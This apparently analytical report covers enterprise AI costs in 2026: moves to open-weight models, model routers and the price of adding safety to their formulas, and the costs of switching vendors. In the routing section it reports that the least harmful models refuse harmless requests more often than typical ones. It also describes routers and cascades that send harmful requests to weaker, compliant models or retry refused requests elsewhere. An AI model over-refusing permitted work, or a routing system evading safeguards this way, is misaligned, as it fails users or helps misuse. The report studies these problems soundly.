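In January, the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, according to 机器之心, and its chief technology officer said he didn't want to see another tenfold rise. Tinder now sends some user requests to open-weight models. Revenium, which helps companies track their AI costs, advises clients to cap each engineer's use of expensive models. Engineers who reach the cap have to switch to cheaper open ones, according to Oman Observer's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*.

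AT&T, the American telephone company, has gone further. It processes about 45 billion tokens a day, runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and aims to reach 70 per cent within a year, according to 机器之心. Its data chief, Andy Markus, said the company moves a task to an open model when that model is cheaper and about as accurate. AT&T has cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by up to 56 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). Some of its open models are American. Holmes's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* reports that the company plans to use models such as Nvidia's Nemotron to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat.

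The next stage of AT&T's plan may save less than its scale suggests. In Menlo's survey, closed models cost an average of 70 cents per million tokens and open models 13 cents. At those prices, moving another 30 per cent of AT&T's tokens to open models would save about $2.8 million a year. The saving could be several times larger if the work now runs on the most expensive models. But if a company of AT&T's size will change models to save a few million dollars, a developer can't assume that large customers will overlook a small charge for safety.

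Other companies have mixed cheap and expensive models. About half the customers of Hex, a data-analysis software company, connected Kimi to their work within two weeks in July, according to 凤凰网. Harvey, a legal AI company, used GLM-5.2 for routine tasks and let it call Anthropic's Fable 5 when a task was too hard.

Open models' share of the tokens used by business customers of Databricks, a data-software company, rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). Most of these customers were probably adding open models rather than replacing closed ones, since use of closed models was also growing quickly. 观察者网 reports that businesses' use of open models grew 22.5-fold over the year to September 2026, while their use of closed models grew 12.1-fold.

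### How the leading developers' prices fell

OpenAI and Anthropic announced price cuts in the late summer of 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that its customers were paying an average of 68 cents per million tokens, 41 per cent less than in March. The average fell partly because customers chose cheaper models, often from the same developer. Some companies had made a mid-priced model the default for all their staff. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks open models contributed little to the fall, because only 6.4 per cent of the businesses that paid for AI used the platforms that supply them.

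Vercel's figures for July show that the average price fell because customers changed their mix of models. If they had kept June's mix, the price would have stayed almost level. Three in five of the larger teams changed at least a quarter of their mix. OpenAI's customers could save money without leaving it, and 85 per cent of the tokens it added that month went to GPT-5-Nano, one of its cheapest models. Anthropic's least expensive model cost about four times as much per token as GPT-5-Nano, so a customer who wanted a very low price had to go to another developer.

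A developer that sells both cheap and expensive models is therefore less likely to lose customers when they economise. If it applies the same safeguards to every model, customers who switch to its cheaper models will still be using models with those safeguards. But those customers also bring in less money, and a safeguard that costs the same for every request takes a larger share of a cheap model's price.

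The analyst Nick Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open models limit what the leading developers can charge, even though they win few customers from them. A bank can get a discount from OpenAI by showing that Kimi would do the work, even if it never intends to use Kimi. If he is right, cheap models reduce the profits that could pay for safety by more than their own sales would suggest. So far the developers' revenue has held up better than their prices. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the biggest spenders on Ramp cut their spending per employee by 9.7 per cent in August, when many engineers were on holiday, but that total AI spending reached a new peak in October.

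### Who takes the cheap model

In March 2026, before most of this happened, the economists Alex Smolin, Dirk Bergemann and Alessandro Bonatti predicted how customers would divide. Their model is described in *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026). They expected people who get little value from AI to take the cheap open model and those who get a lot to stay with premium ones. Closed developers would then cut prices for the customers in between, who would be the most tempted to leave or to split their work between models.

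A simpler calculation shows why customers might divide this way. A buyer should pay for the closed model when a task is worth more than

*(closed price − open price) / (closed success rate − open success rate)*

Suppose the closed model costs $1.00 per task and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, while the open one costs 13 cents and succeeds 85 per cent of the time. The closed model is then the better choice only when a successful result is worth more than $8.70. A buyer would send summaries of routine emails to the open model and a contract review worth $500 to the closed one. If the open model's success rate improves to 92 per cent, the threshold rises to $29.

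By the same formula, adding a 5-cent safety charge to the closed model's price moves the line from $8.70 to $9.20, so the developer loses only the tasks worth between those amounts. Once the open model succeeds 92 per cent of the time, the same charge moves the line by $1.67. As cheap models' success rates get closer to the closed model's, the developer can lose a wider range of tasks to a given safety charge.

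Open models' share of tokens is much larger than their share of spending, which fits the broad prediction that low-value work goes to them.

| Data | Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | June | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, reported by Vaughan-Nichols | August | 56% | 14% |
| Menlo Ventures | September | 19% | 4% |

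The low prices of open models would produce some of this gap even if customers assigned tasks at random. The kind of work each model does is better evidence. In Vercel's July data, Anthropic had more than 80 per cent of the spending on coding agents, although DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens. Lock-in can't explain much of that, because switching models on Vercel takes a one-line change.

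Companies that use cheap models mostly spend heavily on AI. Ramp found that the typical business using a model-serving platform, its rough measure of open-model use, spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the typical AI buyer. Of these businesses, 96.4 per cent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. First-time buyers were still choosing American developers, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. The market has split by task more than by customer, probably because only heavy users save enough to justify the work of comparing models. Ramp's measure would miss companies that run open models on their own servers.

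High-value customers have also chosen cheaper models over the best one. In its first month of wide availability, Fable 5 made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of their spending there. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kharazian concludes that it had reached the limit of what businesses would pay for better performance. These customers mostly chose cheaper closed models, so they had not left the developers with the stronger safeguards.

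The price cuts only partly fit the prediction. OpenAI cut the price of its mid-range model, Terra, in July, but it cut the price of its cheapest model, Luna, far more. OpenAI seems to have wanted to win back the low-value work that goes to open rivals in the Toulouse model.

Open models are also moving into higher-value work. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models on Vercel, yet they accounted for nearly all of the growth in open models' share of spending in July. Much of K3's early use was long, complex agent work. In August Harvey, which had previously built its product on closed models, announced a legal model built on Kimi K3. According to Fortune, it outperformed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Lawyers are among the highest-value customers. Such customers seem to stay with closed developers for the quality of the work, and may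 leave once an open model matches it.

### Bans and refusals

Some governments and companies did refuse DeepSeek. Italy's privacy regulator blocked its chatbot on 30 January 2025 because of how the company handled Italians' personal data. Running a copy of R1 on an Italian server would have avoided that problem. A few days later, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices on security grounds. Both decisions protected users and their data.

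Digital Realty never puts customer data into outside frontier models, according to one of its directors. That rules out Anthropic and OpenAI too, so the policy is not about China. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, encouraged this kind of worry while promoting his company's own approach, warning that businesses pay for AI twice, once in tokens and again by handing over their proprietary data. For a company with this concern, the safest choice may be an open model on its own servers, which would give it a reason to leave a more careful developer even if the open model has much weaker protection against misuse by other people.

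凤凰网 mentions proposals within the Trump administration to ban Chinese models altogether. These proposals are mainly about nationality. They would forbid an American company to run GLM on a server in Texas but allow it to run an American open model that was just as easy to jailbreak. Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir signed a letter in July urging restraint towards open models, and Microsoft was considering offering DeepSeek's models.

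None of these refusals depended on whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon or attack a hospital. DeepSeek's models did badly in the tests, but a ban on Chinese models would do little to reduce that danger. Attackers could keep using the copies they had already downloaded, and the law-abiding companies that would follow the ban were never likely to misuse the models.

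## How model routers choose, and whether safety enters the choice

A company that sends routine work to a cheap open model and hard work to a closed one has to decide which requests are routine. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of requests, so many companies leave it to a model router, which follows a formula. Safety affects the router's choice only if somebody has included it in that formula or limited which models the router may use.

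### Scores and cascades

Most routers predict how well each model would answer a request, subtract its cost multiplied by a weight, *w*, and pick the model with the highest score:

*score = predicted quality − w × cost*

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, give an equivalent formula with the weight on quality instead of cost.

Suppose a strong model costs 4 cents a request and a cheap one 0.2 cents. The router scores each model by its predicted chance of giving a good answer, out of 100, minus 10 points for each cent of cost. On an easy request, the strong model's chance is 98 per cent and the cheap one's is 95. The strong model scores 58 and the cheap one 93, so the router picks the cheap one. On a hard request, where their chances are 90 and 40 per cent, the router picks the strong model, which scores 50 to the cheap one's 38.

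The hard part of routing is predicting the quality of an answer before any model has given one. RouteLLM, one of the best-known early routers, estimates the chance that a strong model's answer to a request would beat a weak model's. It was trained on 80,000 match-ups from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and on 120,000 artificial examples.

FrugalGPT, another early system, used a cascade, which tries a cheap model first, checks the answer, and passes the request to a stronger model if the answer is poor. If 70 per cent of the cheap model's answers pass, every request costs 0.2 cents for the first attempt and 30 per cent cost another 4 cents for the second, for an average of 1.4 cents. A router that perfectly predicted which requests needed the stronger model would cost slightly less, because it would skip the failed first attempts. If its checker looks only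 for useful answers, a cascade can also undo a safeguard by treating a refusal as a failure and trying another model.

Later researchers have mostly worked on better predictions. According to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), existing routers differ mainly in how they predict quality and cost. *RouteJudge* (2026) adds that researchers usually judge a router by how well its chosen models score on a fixed benchmark. If that benchmark contains no dangerous requests, sending such requests to safer models does not improve the router's score.

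### What a safety minimum costs

A customer that used the strong model for everything would pay 4 cents a request. Sending 70 per cent of requests to the cheap model cuts the average to 1.34 cents:

*0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.34*

Suppose the customer sets a minimum safety standard that the cheap model fails. Another model meets it, does the easy work equally well and costs 0.6 cents. Switching to that model raises the average cost by about 21 per cent, to 1.62 cents. The customer still pays about 60 per cent less than it would for the strong model alone.

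The increase depends on how much of the work is easy:

| Share of requests that are easy | Average cost without the minimum | Average cost with the minimum | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.10 cents | 2.30 cents | 10% |
| 70% | 1.34 cents | 1.62 cents | 21% |
| 95% | 0.39 cents | 0.77 cents | 97% |

The minimum is therefore most costly for customers that have moved the most work to cheap models, and the growing share of open models suggests that the number of such customers rises each month. The minimum would cost far more if no cheap model passed, because every request would then go to the strong model. The bill of the customer in the middle row would triple.

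A minimum also gives the cheap model's developer a strong reason to improve, because a model that fails it loses all of this customer's easy requests. To win them back, the developer could spend almost 0.4 cents a request on safeguards, twice the model's current price, and still undercut the 0.6-cent model.

### Where safety could enter

A customer could instead add safety to the score, with its own weight, *s*:

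*score = predicted quality + s × safety − w × cost*

Suppose the 0.2-cent and 0.6-cent models are equally good at an easy request, but independent testers rate them 50 and 90 out of 100 for safety. The cheap model starts 4 points ahead because of its price. The safer model wins only if the safety weight *s* is above 0.1. At any lower weight, the cheap model's price advantage outweighs its lower safety score. A minimum safety score would instead exclude any model that fell below it, whatever its price.

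The simplest way to bring safety into a router's choice is a list of approved vendors or models. This is crude, since a model is either on the list or off it, but nobody has to turn safety into a number. A bank's security team can review five models, approve three and let the router choose among those.

Kassem and colleagues tested what can happen when a router uses none of these methods. They gave several routers 50 harmful requests and let them choose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a much weaker model. One router sent only 4 per cent of the harmful requests to GPT-4o, although it sent even simple arithmetic there. Mistral complied with all the harmful requests, while GPT-4o refused them all unless the testers used a sophisticated attack. A company using this router would therefore have lacked GPT-4o's better safeguards for most harmful requests.

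The routers varied a lot. Another router sent 48 per cent of the harmful requests to GPT-4o, about what chance would produce. Both models are now old, but a router using the basic formula could still make the same mistake with newer ones, because a harmful request can look easy.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, built a router that tries to avoid it. It estimates the probability, *p*, that a request is security-sensitive and makes two predictions about each model, one for usefulness and one for security. It combines them as

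*quality = (1 − p) × usefulness + p × security*

and then weighs the result against cost. Security hardly matters when the request is for a recipe, but it dominates when the request is for malware.

The two predictions often favour different models. Of the 12 open-weight models tested, the most secure ranked ninth for usefulness. Zhang and colleagues then tested the routers on security-sensitive requests from sources that none of them had trained on. Their own router closed nearly half the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly, while the best existing router closed a fifth. The existing router that did best on familiar requests closed almost none of it.

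"Security" in this study covers both resisting hijackers and refusing to help criminals. A self-interested customer could adopt the method but keep only the resistance to hijackers.

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) doubt that choosing a safe model for each request achieves much. They tested a safety router on kinds of harm missing from its training data and compared it with always using the model that had looked safest in that data. The typical difference was zero, and in more than 80 per cent of trials the router picked that model every time. Zhang and colleagues mainly compared their router with other routers, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that a well-chosen list of models might achieve most of what a safety router could. But a customer that cares only about preventing harm may get an overcautious model. In a pool of 44 models, the least harmful refused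 harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median.

### What the routers on sale do

*RADE* (2026) argues that any router in everyday use is already a safety policy, because it decides how capable a model each request gets and how much checking the answer receives. But OpenRouter, Microsoft, Amazon and LiteLLM (which makes software for connecting to many models) all explain what their routers weigh, and none lists the safety of the model.

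| Router | What it weighs | What a customer gets by default | How a customer can restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter Auto Router | Task difficulty, live prices, benchmark results | Any supported model that the account's settings permit | Lists of allowed and excluded models, data rules |
| Microsoft model router | Predicted quality and cost | "Balanced" mode and the full pool of models | A chosen subset of models |
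| Amazon Bedrock prompt routing | Predicted difference in quality, and cost | Two models from one family | Choice of the two models |
| LiteLLM adaptive router | Quality and cost | Models that the customer has listed | The list itself |

A company may still run a misuse filter on every request, whichever model answers. But the routers' documentation describes only approved lists, not a safety score or a minimum safety standard.

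OpenRouter's defaults have favoured low cost. *Auto Router*, the company's guide to an earlier version of its router, describes a dial that customers can set from 0 for the best quality to 10 for the lowest cost. The default is 7. *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* describes the system that replaced it in August 2026. The new router sorted each request into one of about 30 task types and looked up which models customers had spent the most on for that type of task in the past week. By default, it chose from the cheapest of five price bands.

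*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) describes this as choosing by popularity instead of predicted quality. A hospital that used the default would have had its models chosen by app developers' preferences, even if those developers were indifferent to safety. OpenRouter's current documentation describes a different method, in which a small model rates each request and the router weighs that rating against prices and benchmarks.

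Microsoft's *model-router* lists 43 models from seven developers, including xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Microsoft recommends using a subset as a "compliance gate", where the security team approves certain models and the router can't use a new one until the customer adds it. A customer that doesn't choose a subset gets the full pool and whatever Microsoft adds later.

InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) describes one such update, in which customers on the default settings received new models automatically. A new model can change which requests an application refuses. InfoQ also reports that the router can't select Claude until the customer has deployed it separately. A customer that accepts the defaults could therefore have DeepSeek in its pool but not Claude, probably without ever having decided on that.

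Amazon's router is much narrower. According to AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock*, it chooses between exactly two models from the same family, such as a small and a large Claude. The customer names a fallback model and sets how much better the other must be before the router switches to it. Because both models come from the same developer, the router can't move work to a more or less careful one.

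Existing restrictions on routing mostly protect the buyer. Mills reports that companies can tell a router which providers they trust with their data. OpenRouter lets customers require that nobody keeps their prompts, which could rule out a developer that stores data to watch for misuse. Customers can also use an approved list to protect outsiders, but they have to do the research themselves.

### Savings and who reports them

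Companies adopt routers mainly to save money. The construction company McCarthy Building said its quarterly token use fell by 60 per cent from a year earlier because of Evolve, a routing tool from the software company Palantir, according to 潘 in *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*. Palantir says that in one case Evolve cut computing costs by 97 per cent by replacing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4 Nano. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, says its router matched Fable 5's score on a coding benchmark at 35 per cent lower cost.

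Palantir and Cognition sell these products and chose which results to publish. Evolve also rewrites prompts and stops software from sending the same request twice, so routing may explain only part of McCarthy's saving. Palantir's 97 per cent came from switching between two OpenAI models, so OpenAI kept the work.

Other vendors claim smaller savings. AWS promises up to 30 per cent. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* reports a saving of 51.1 per cent, or $12,249, on about 273,000 real requests over four months. In OpenRouter's own tests on five benchmarks, the default setting of its August router cost about a third less in total than the old router. The benchmarks covered knowledge, banking tasks, search, research and coding, but not safety. Shriyash Upadhyay, who founded the routing company Martian, told The Information that routers with impressive benchmark results don't always do as well in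 practice. He sells a competing router, but he has little reason to make his own industry look bad.

Nobody has published how much of the world's AI use passes through automatic routers. OpenRouter (2026) says it processes more than 10 trillion tokens a day, but that total includes requests in which the customer names the model. Its older automatic router picked Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and OpenAI's far stronger GPT-5.5 about 10 per cent of the time, according to 潘. The programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot also have routers, offered as an "Auto" option, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

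Stripe's agreement to buy OpenRouter shows how valuable investors think this position is. Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026) mentions a $1.3 billion valuation from earlier in the year, and the reported price was several times that. In its announcement, Stripe says OpenRouter chooses models by "task complexity, price, speed, and reliability". OpenRouter promises to base its choices only on what is best for the user. That should reassure customers who worry that Stripe will favour certain developers, but the promise doesn't cover people a user might harm.

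OpenRouter earns a percentage of what customers spend. Moving a customer from 4 cents to 1.34 cents a request cuts OpenRouter's fee by two thirds, so it profits from cheap routing only if low prices bring in much more traffic. It has no similar financial reason to favour safer models unless customers ask for them.

### One name, several services

Even with a list of safe models, a customer may not know enough about what will answer a request. After OpenRouter's software picks an open-weight model, it also picks a host, the company that will run the model, based on price, speed, reliability and the customer's preferences. Li and colleagues studied this second choice with late-2025 data from AI Ping, a Chinese service that connects customers to many hosts. The share of requests that got a slow response ranged from under 0.3 per cent at some hosts to nearly 5 per cent at others. Some hosts accepted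 less text than others selling the same model, and some reported success but returned an empty answer.

These differences make routing worthwhile even when the model stays the same. About 1.5 million requests to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan when routed among hosts, 37.8 per cent less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at the official price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routing raised average speed by about 90 per cent. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits from such findings, and the study didn't test whether the cheaper hosts' answers were equally good. Routing doesn't always aim for the lowest price, since 77.1 per cent of AI Ping's default configurations put performance ahead of price.

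The differences that matter for safety are harder to see. Li and colleagues warn that a host may compress a model, train it further, add a safety filter or alter prompts without changing the model's name. A laboratory could find that a model resists jailbreaks on one host, but a router could then send the customer's requests to another host that has removed the filter. An approved list therefore needs to name hosts as well as models, and somebody has to retest them because hosts change their services.

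The risk term in Li and colleagues' formula for choosing a host covers timeouts, badly formatted output, lost text, billing problems and hidden changes to the model, all of which mainly hurt the customer.

### Who sets the defaults

If most customers leave a router's settings alone, whoever chose them decides which developers get the work. Suppose a router has 10,000 customers that each send a million requests a month, with the costs in the earlier example and 70 per cent easy requests. If the router's owner makes the safety minimum the default and 90 per cent of customers keep it, the developer of the unsafe model loses $12.6 million in monthly sales. Campaigners would have to persuade 9,000 companies individually to get the same result. If the minimum were published, the developer could also see which test it had failed, which it couldn't learn from a fall in sales.

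But each of those 9,000 customers would pay $2,800 a month more, and a rival router with no minimum could offer them a bill 17 per cent lower. Router owners can undercut each other just as developers can, and changing routers may take only a few lines of code. A default that customers can switch off is safer for the owner than a fixed rule, because customers who object can change the setting instead of leaving. How many would do so is unknown. An InfoQ journalist thinks most of Microsoft's customers won't have changed the setting that limits their pool, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

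A company's own technology team doesn't have to worry about rival routers when it chooses models. At a firm with 20,000 programmers, a few engineers may choose for everyone, and they could add a safety minimum that no individual programmer would ask for. They could also just choose the cheapest model that works, because their employer will notice a 21 per cent increase in the bill but probably won't notice if the models get better at refusing to help people outside the firm build weapons.

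Anyone who wanted to set a minimum safety score would also need scores for dozens or hundreds of models, updated as quickly as developers release new ones. Routers can read prices automatically, and benchmark results are plentiful, but safety results arrive late and cover few models. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, included no safety results. Anyone without these scores can still exclude models with a known bad safety record.

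Determined attackers can choose their own model, so a better default would mostly prevent misuse of ordinary products, such as a travel agency's chatbot, whose users can't control which model answers.

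## What it costs a company to change AI vendor, including cloud contracts

A router can send a request to another model almost instantly, but a company that has built a product around one model has much more to change. Replit, whose software lets people build apps by describing them, had shifted most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI by October 2026. It changed its code in a few hours and adjusted its product in a few days, according to 智东西's *曝OpenAI拿下超6.7亿年单！打“骨折”、送额度、配工程师，就为了抢Anthropic客户* (2026), a Chinese account of a report in The Information. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio, which makes search software for businesses, took a couple of months over its first migration, even though it was only moving from one OpenAI model to another.

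### Rewriting prompts

A company changing vendor first has to check its prompts, the written instructions its software sends to the model with each request. Tursio's product calls a model 33 times on average to turn a manager's question into a database query. Tursio wrote its prompts for GPT-4-32k, and they passed every test on that model. The same prompts passed 98 per cent of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview.

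The newer models left out sorting instructions and made up names for database columns. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks that Tursio's software couldn't read. Tursio fixed all the failures on GPT-4.1 by writing more explicit prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page. Even two failures in a hundred can matter, because a sales report that uses the wrong column can mislead a customer without anyone noticing.

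*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model, unchanged, on other models. Of 49 such transfers, 31 improved the second model's performance at chess puzzles, 16 made it worse and two changed nothing. One model's prompt helped all seven other models, while another's hurt five. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed prompts reduced accuracy on a test of logical inference by an average of 1.4 per cent, and about nine in ten answers stayed the same.

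Most prompts survive a move reasonably well, but a company can't easily tell in advance which ones will fail. Model size is a poor guide. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts from a small Gemma model worked well on all the other models tested, while the least portable ones came from a mid-sized Qwen model. Staying with the same developer doesn't avoid the problem, since the best prompt templates can fail to transfer even within one family of models, according to earlier work summarised in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026).

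These experiments used tasks with clear right answers. A bank's prompts may run to many pages and include rules about tone, law and when to call a human, so its switch to another vendor could go better or worse than the experiments' averages.

### Repeating the tests

Because prompts fail unpredictably, the company has to test everything again. The best public account comes from Verint, which makes customer-service software. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement, in a product that answers questions for call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month.

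Verint tested 11 models from five developers on 451 questions. Three assessors graded 146 answers by hand to check how reliable automatic grading was. Verint ruled out two open-weight models from OpenAI because they couldn't keep to the output format the product needed. It ruled out others because they were too slow or because it couldn't be confident they were as accurate as the old model.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the most accurate answers of the finalists, but it was expensive and unavailable in several of the regions Verint serves. Verint chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests involving files. Nearly all the effort went into finding out that the old prompt worked well on the new models and that attempts to improve it for Nova made no clear difference.

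Verint says it has to replace a retired model about once every 12 months. Tursio had a year's notice before OpenAI shut down GPT-4-32k, but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview. Even a customer that stays with the same developer therefore pays for new tests and prompts every year or so, and switching developers at that point adds much less cost than usual. Verint moved this product away from Anthropic during one of these replacements.

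It could also have been a chance to choose a safer model. Before testing quality, Verint excluded models that failed its checks on bias, privacy, legal compliance, licensing, cost and regional availability. It also preferred models that replied "I don't know" to models that gave confident wrong answers. These checks mostly protect Verint and its customers. Casey and colleagues don't mention any check on whether a model would help somebody commit a crime, and Verint would have had little reason to pay for one for a call-centre product.

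### Agents, stored data and staff

An agent, which uses a model to take actions, is harder to move to a new vendor than a chatbot. It needs a description of each tool, permission to use it, and code that turns the model's output into an action, and the company has to check all of these again when it changes models. If the new model writes a refund as "$40.00" where the payment software requires "40", the refund may fail. If it puts the order number in the wrong field, a customer could get somebody else's refund.

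Replit did this quickly partly because it had already done much of the work. On 31 July 2026, Replit (2026) announced that users could choose the main model behind its agent. In August it launched a free service that ran only on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and Fortune (2026) reported that the two companies had worked together since GPT-3. A hospital connected to only one vendor is unlikely to switch within hours.

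Stored context, such as past conversations and company documents, is mostly text and fairly easy to copy. But a company that has paid to tune a closed model usually can't take the tuned version with it and has to train another, though it can reuse its training examples. Some systems also learn a "soft prompt" for each user, which is a list of numbers instead of words. *Don't Start Over* (2026) explains that soft prompts don't fit a model with a different internal design, and proposes training a converter so that the company needn't learn every user's preferences again.

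The security team then has to approve the new vendor, which can take time and leaves fewer vendors to choose from. Verint rejected many models at this stage, before anyone had looked at their answers.

Staff habits also make it harder to change vendor, though perhaps less than vendors hope. At Rippling, a maker of personnel software, Anthropic's models did 57 per cent of several hundred engineers' coding work in May 2026 and OpenAI's did 16 per cent. By late October, Anthropic's share had fallen to 18 per cent and OpenAI's had risen to 52 per cent, according to 智东西. The engineers had already been using both companies' models, so they had little to learn.

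Atomicwork, which automates technical support, moved more slowly. It began training new engineers on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but still spent far more on Claude Code (about $2 million) than on Codex (nearly $300,000). An employer can also take a tool away. Microsoft began cancelling its engineers' Claude Code licences less than six months after handing out thousands of them, according to a report in The Verge cited by *OpenAI Slips Codex Into ChatGPT as Microsoft Pulls Claude Code*. But Microsoft sells a competing coding tool, so it had its own reasons to put up with complaints.

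### Lost discounts

A customer that has promised a minimum spend and leaves halfway through the year may lose its discount or still owe the money.

Anthropic's discount for committed purchases is about 15 per cent, according to managers at three software companies whose accounts appear in Michael Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (2026), a commentary on a report by The Information. The discount ends as soon as the customer has used up its commitment. The customer must then negotiate a new contract or pay the list price, which is about 18 per cent more than the discounted price (1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18). OpenAI continues its discount through the end of the following month. Amazon, Microsoft and Google usually continue theirs until the agreement ends.

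Anthropic's rule affects a lot of spending. More than 1,000 companies each spent over $1 million with Anthropic in the year to June 2026, and more than 100 of them spent over $10 million.

### How long a move takes to pay for itself

Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on a model, and a rival offers to do the same work for 30 per cent less. Migration would cost $400,000, and leaving early would forfeit discounts worth $250,000. The payback period in months is

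*payback = 12 × (migration cost + forfeited discount) / (yearly bill × price gap)*

With these figures the company saves $50,000 a month and needs 13 months to recover its $650,000. If the price gap lasts only six months, it saves $300,000 and ends up $350,000 worse off than if it had stayed.

Price gaps can shrink that fast. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Opus 5.5, priced 20 per cent below the previous Opus model. A similar cut by the vendor in the example would reduce the annual saving from $600,000 to $200,000.

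The table shows how the payback period changes in other situations.

| Situation | One-off cost | Saving per month | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $650,000 | $50,000 | 13 months |
| Rival pays half the migration cost | $450,000 | $50,000 | 9 months |
| Old model is retiring, and replacing it with the same vendor's new one would cost $300,000 | $350,000 | $50,000 | 7 months |
| Old vendor's 15 per cent discount has just ended | $400,000 | $79,000 | 5 months |
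| Rival is only 5 per cent cheaper | $650,000 | $8,300 | 78 months |

A discount that ends abruptly makes leaving much more attractive, because the company has nothing left to forfeit and its current vendor has just become more expensive. Anthropic's rule is meant to get customers to sign bigger contracts, but it also gives them a good time to leave. If all of a company's further use is at the list price, switching pays for itself in about five months, so even a six-month price gap would be enough.

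The last row matters most for safety. If a vendor charged 5 per cent more because of a safeguard, this customer would need six and a half years to recover the cost of switching to avoid the charge. It would still need four years if it switched at renewal, when it would have no discount to lose. The same costs make it harder to leave a careless vendor. If a safer rival charged the same price and the company expected to use it for two years, the extra safety would have to be worth $325,000 a year, about 16 per cent of the bill, to justify switching.

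Migration costs don't rise in proportion to the bill, however. Replit's new contract with OpenAI is worth more than $100 million a year. If a customer with a $100 million annual bill could save 30 per cent by switching, a $1 million migration would pay for itself in 12 days. Switching to avoid a 5 per cent safety charge would save $5 million a year, so the migration would pay for itself in less than three months. Switching costs therefore deter medium-sized customers much more than the largest ones.

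### One cloud, many models

A cloud marketplace removes several of these switching costs. Amazon sells Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and Microsoft's catalogue also includes models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A bank that already buys Claude through Amazon can move to a GPT model without signing up a new supplier. Its security team has already approved how Amazon stores data and controls access, so the team mainly has to check the model itself. The bank must still test its prompts and agents with the new model.

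A spending commitment makes switching models easier still, as long as the bank stays with Amazon. Say the bank has promised to spend $10 million with Amazon this year and expects $2 million of that to go on Claude. If it switches to another model in Amazon's catalogue that counts towards the commitment, it still meets its target. If that model is cheaper, the bank can spend the difference on storage or computing.

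If the cheaper model is available only on another cloud, for $1.4 million, the bank's spending with Amazon falls to $8 million, but it still owes Amazon the full $10 million. Unless it can find another use for the remaining $2 million, it pays $11.4 million in all, which is 14 per cent more than before, even though the new model costs 30 per cent less.

The bank can therefore choose freely among the models in the catalogue but pays a penalty for going outside it. If the safest model is on another cloud, the bank may never seriously consider it. The easy security approval doesn't help much, because it covers how the cloud handles the bank's data and provides very little evidence of whether a model would help a stranger make a weapon.

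McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through cloud providers. In 2025 the share was 47 per cent, through Amazon and Google. Some customers who buy through a cloud provider could switch to a rival in the same catalogue more easily than those who buy directly from Anthropic. But others probably use Claude because it was already in the catalogue, and might otherwise have chosen something else.

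### The contract disputes of autumn 2026

Annual contracts give customers a regular chance to bargain. Software vendors normally use renewals to persuade customers to commit to more, but Palazzolo reported in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* that some large AI customers refused in the autumn of 2026.

Replit had meant to stay with Anthropic, according to 智东西. Anthropic would continue its discount only if Replit promised to spend more. OpenAI offered a discount of more than 30 per cent, and Replit accepted. Switching took less time than the negotiations with Anthropic had.

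OpenAI made other kinds of offer too:

- DataCamp, a training company, could have 40 per cent off the models it uses to develop its own products if its programmers gave up Claude Code and other rival tools for Codex.
- A bank that was thinking of giving some work to Claude got twice as many ChatGPT accounts, 500 in all, for the same $40,000 a year. It stayed with ChatGPT.
- Atomicwork received free credits from OpenAI and from Khosla Ventures, an investor in OpenAI.
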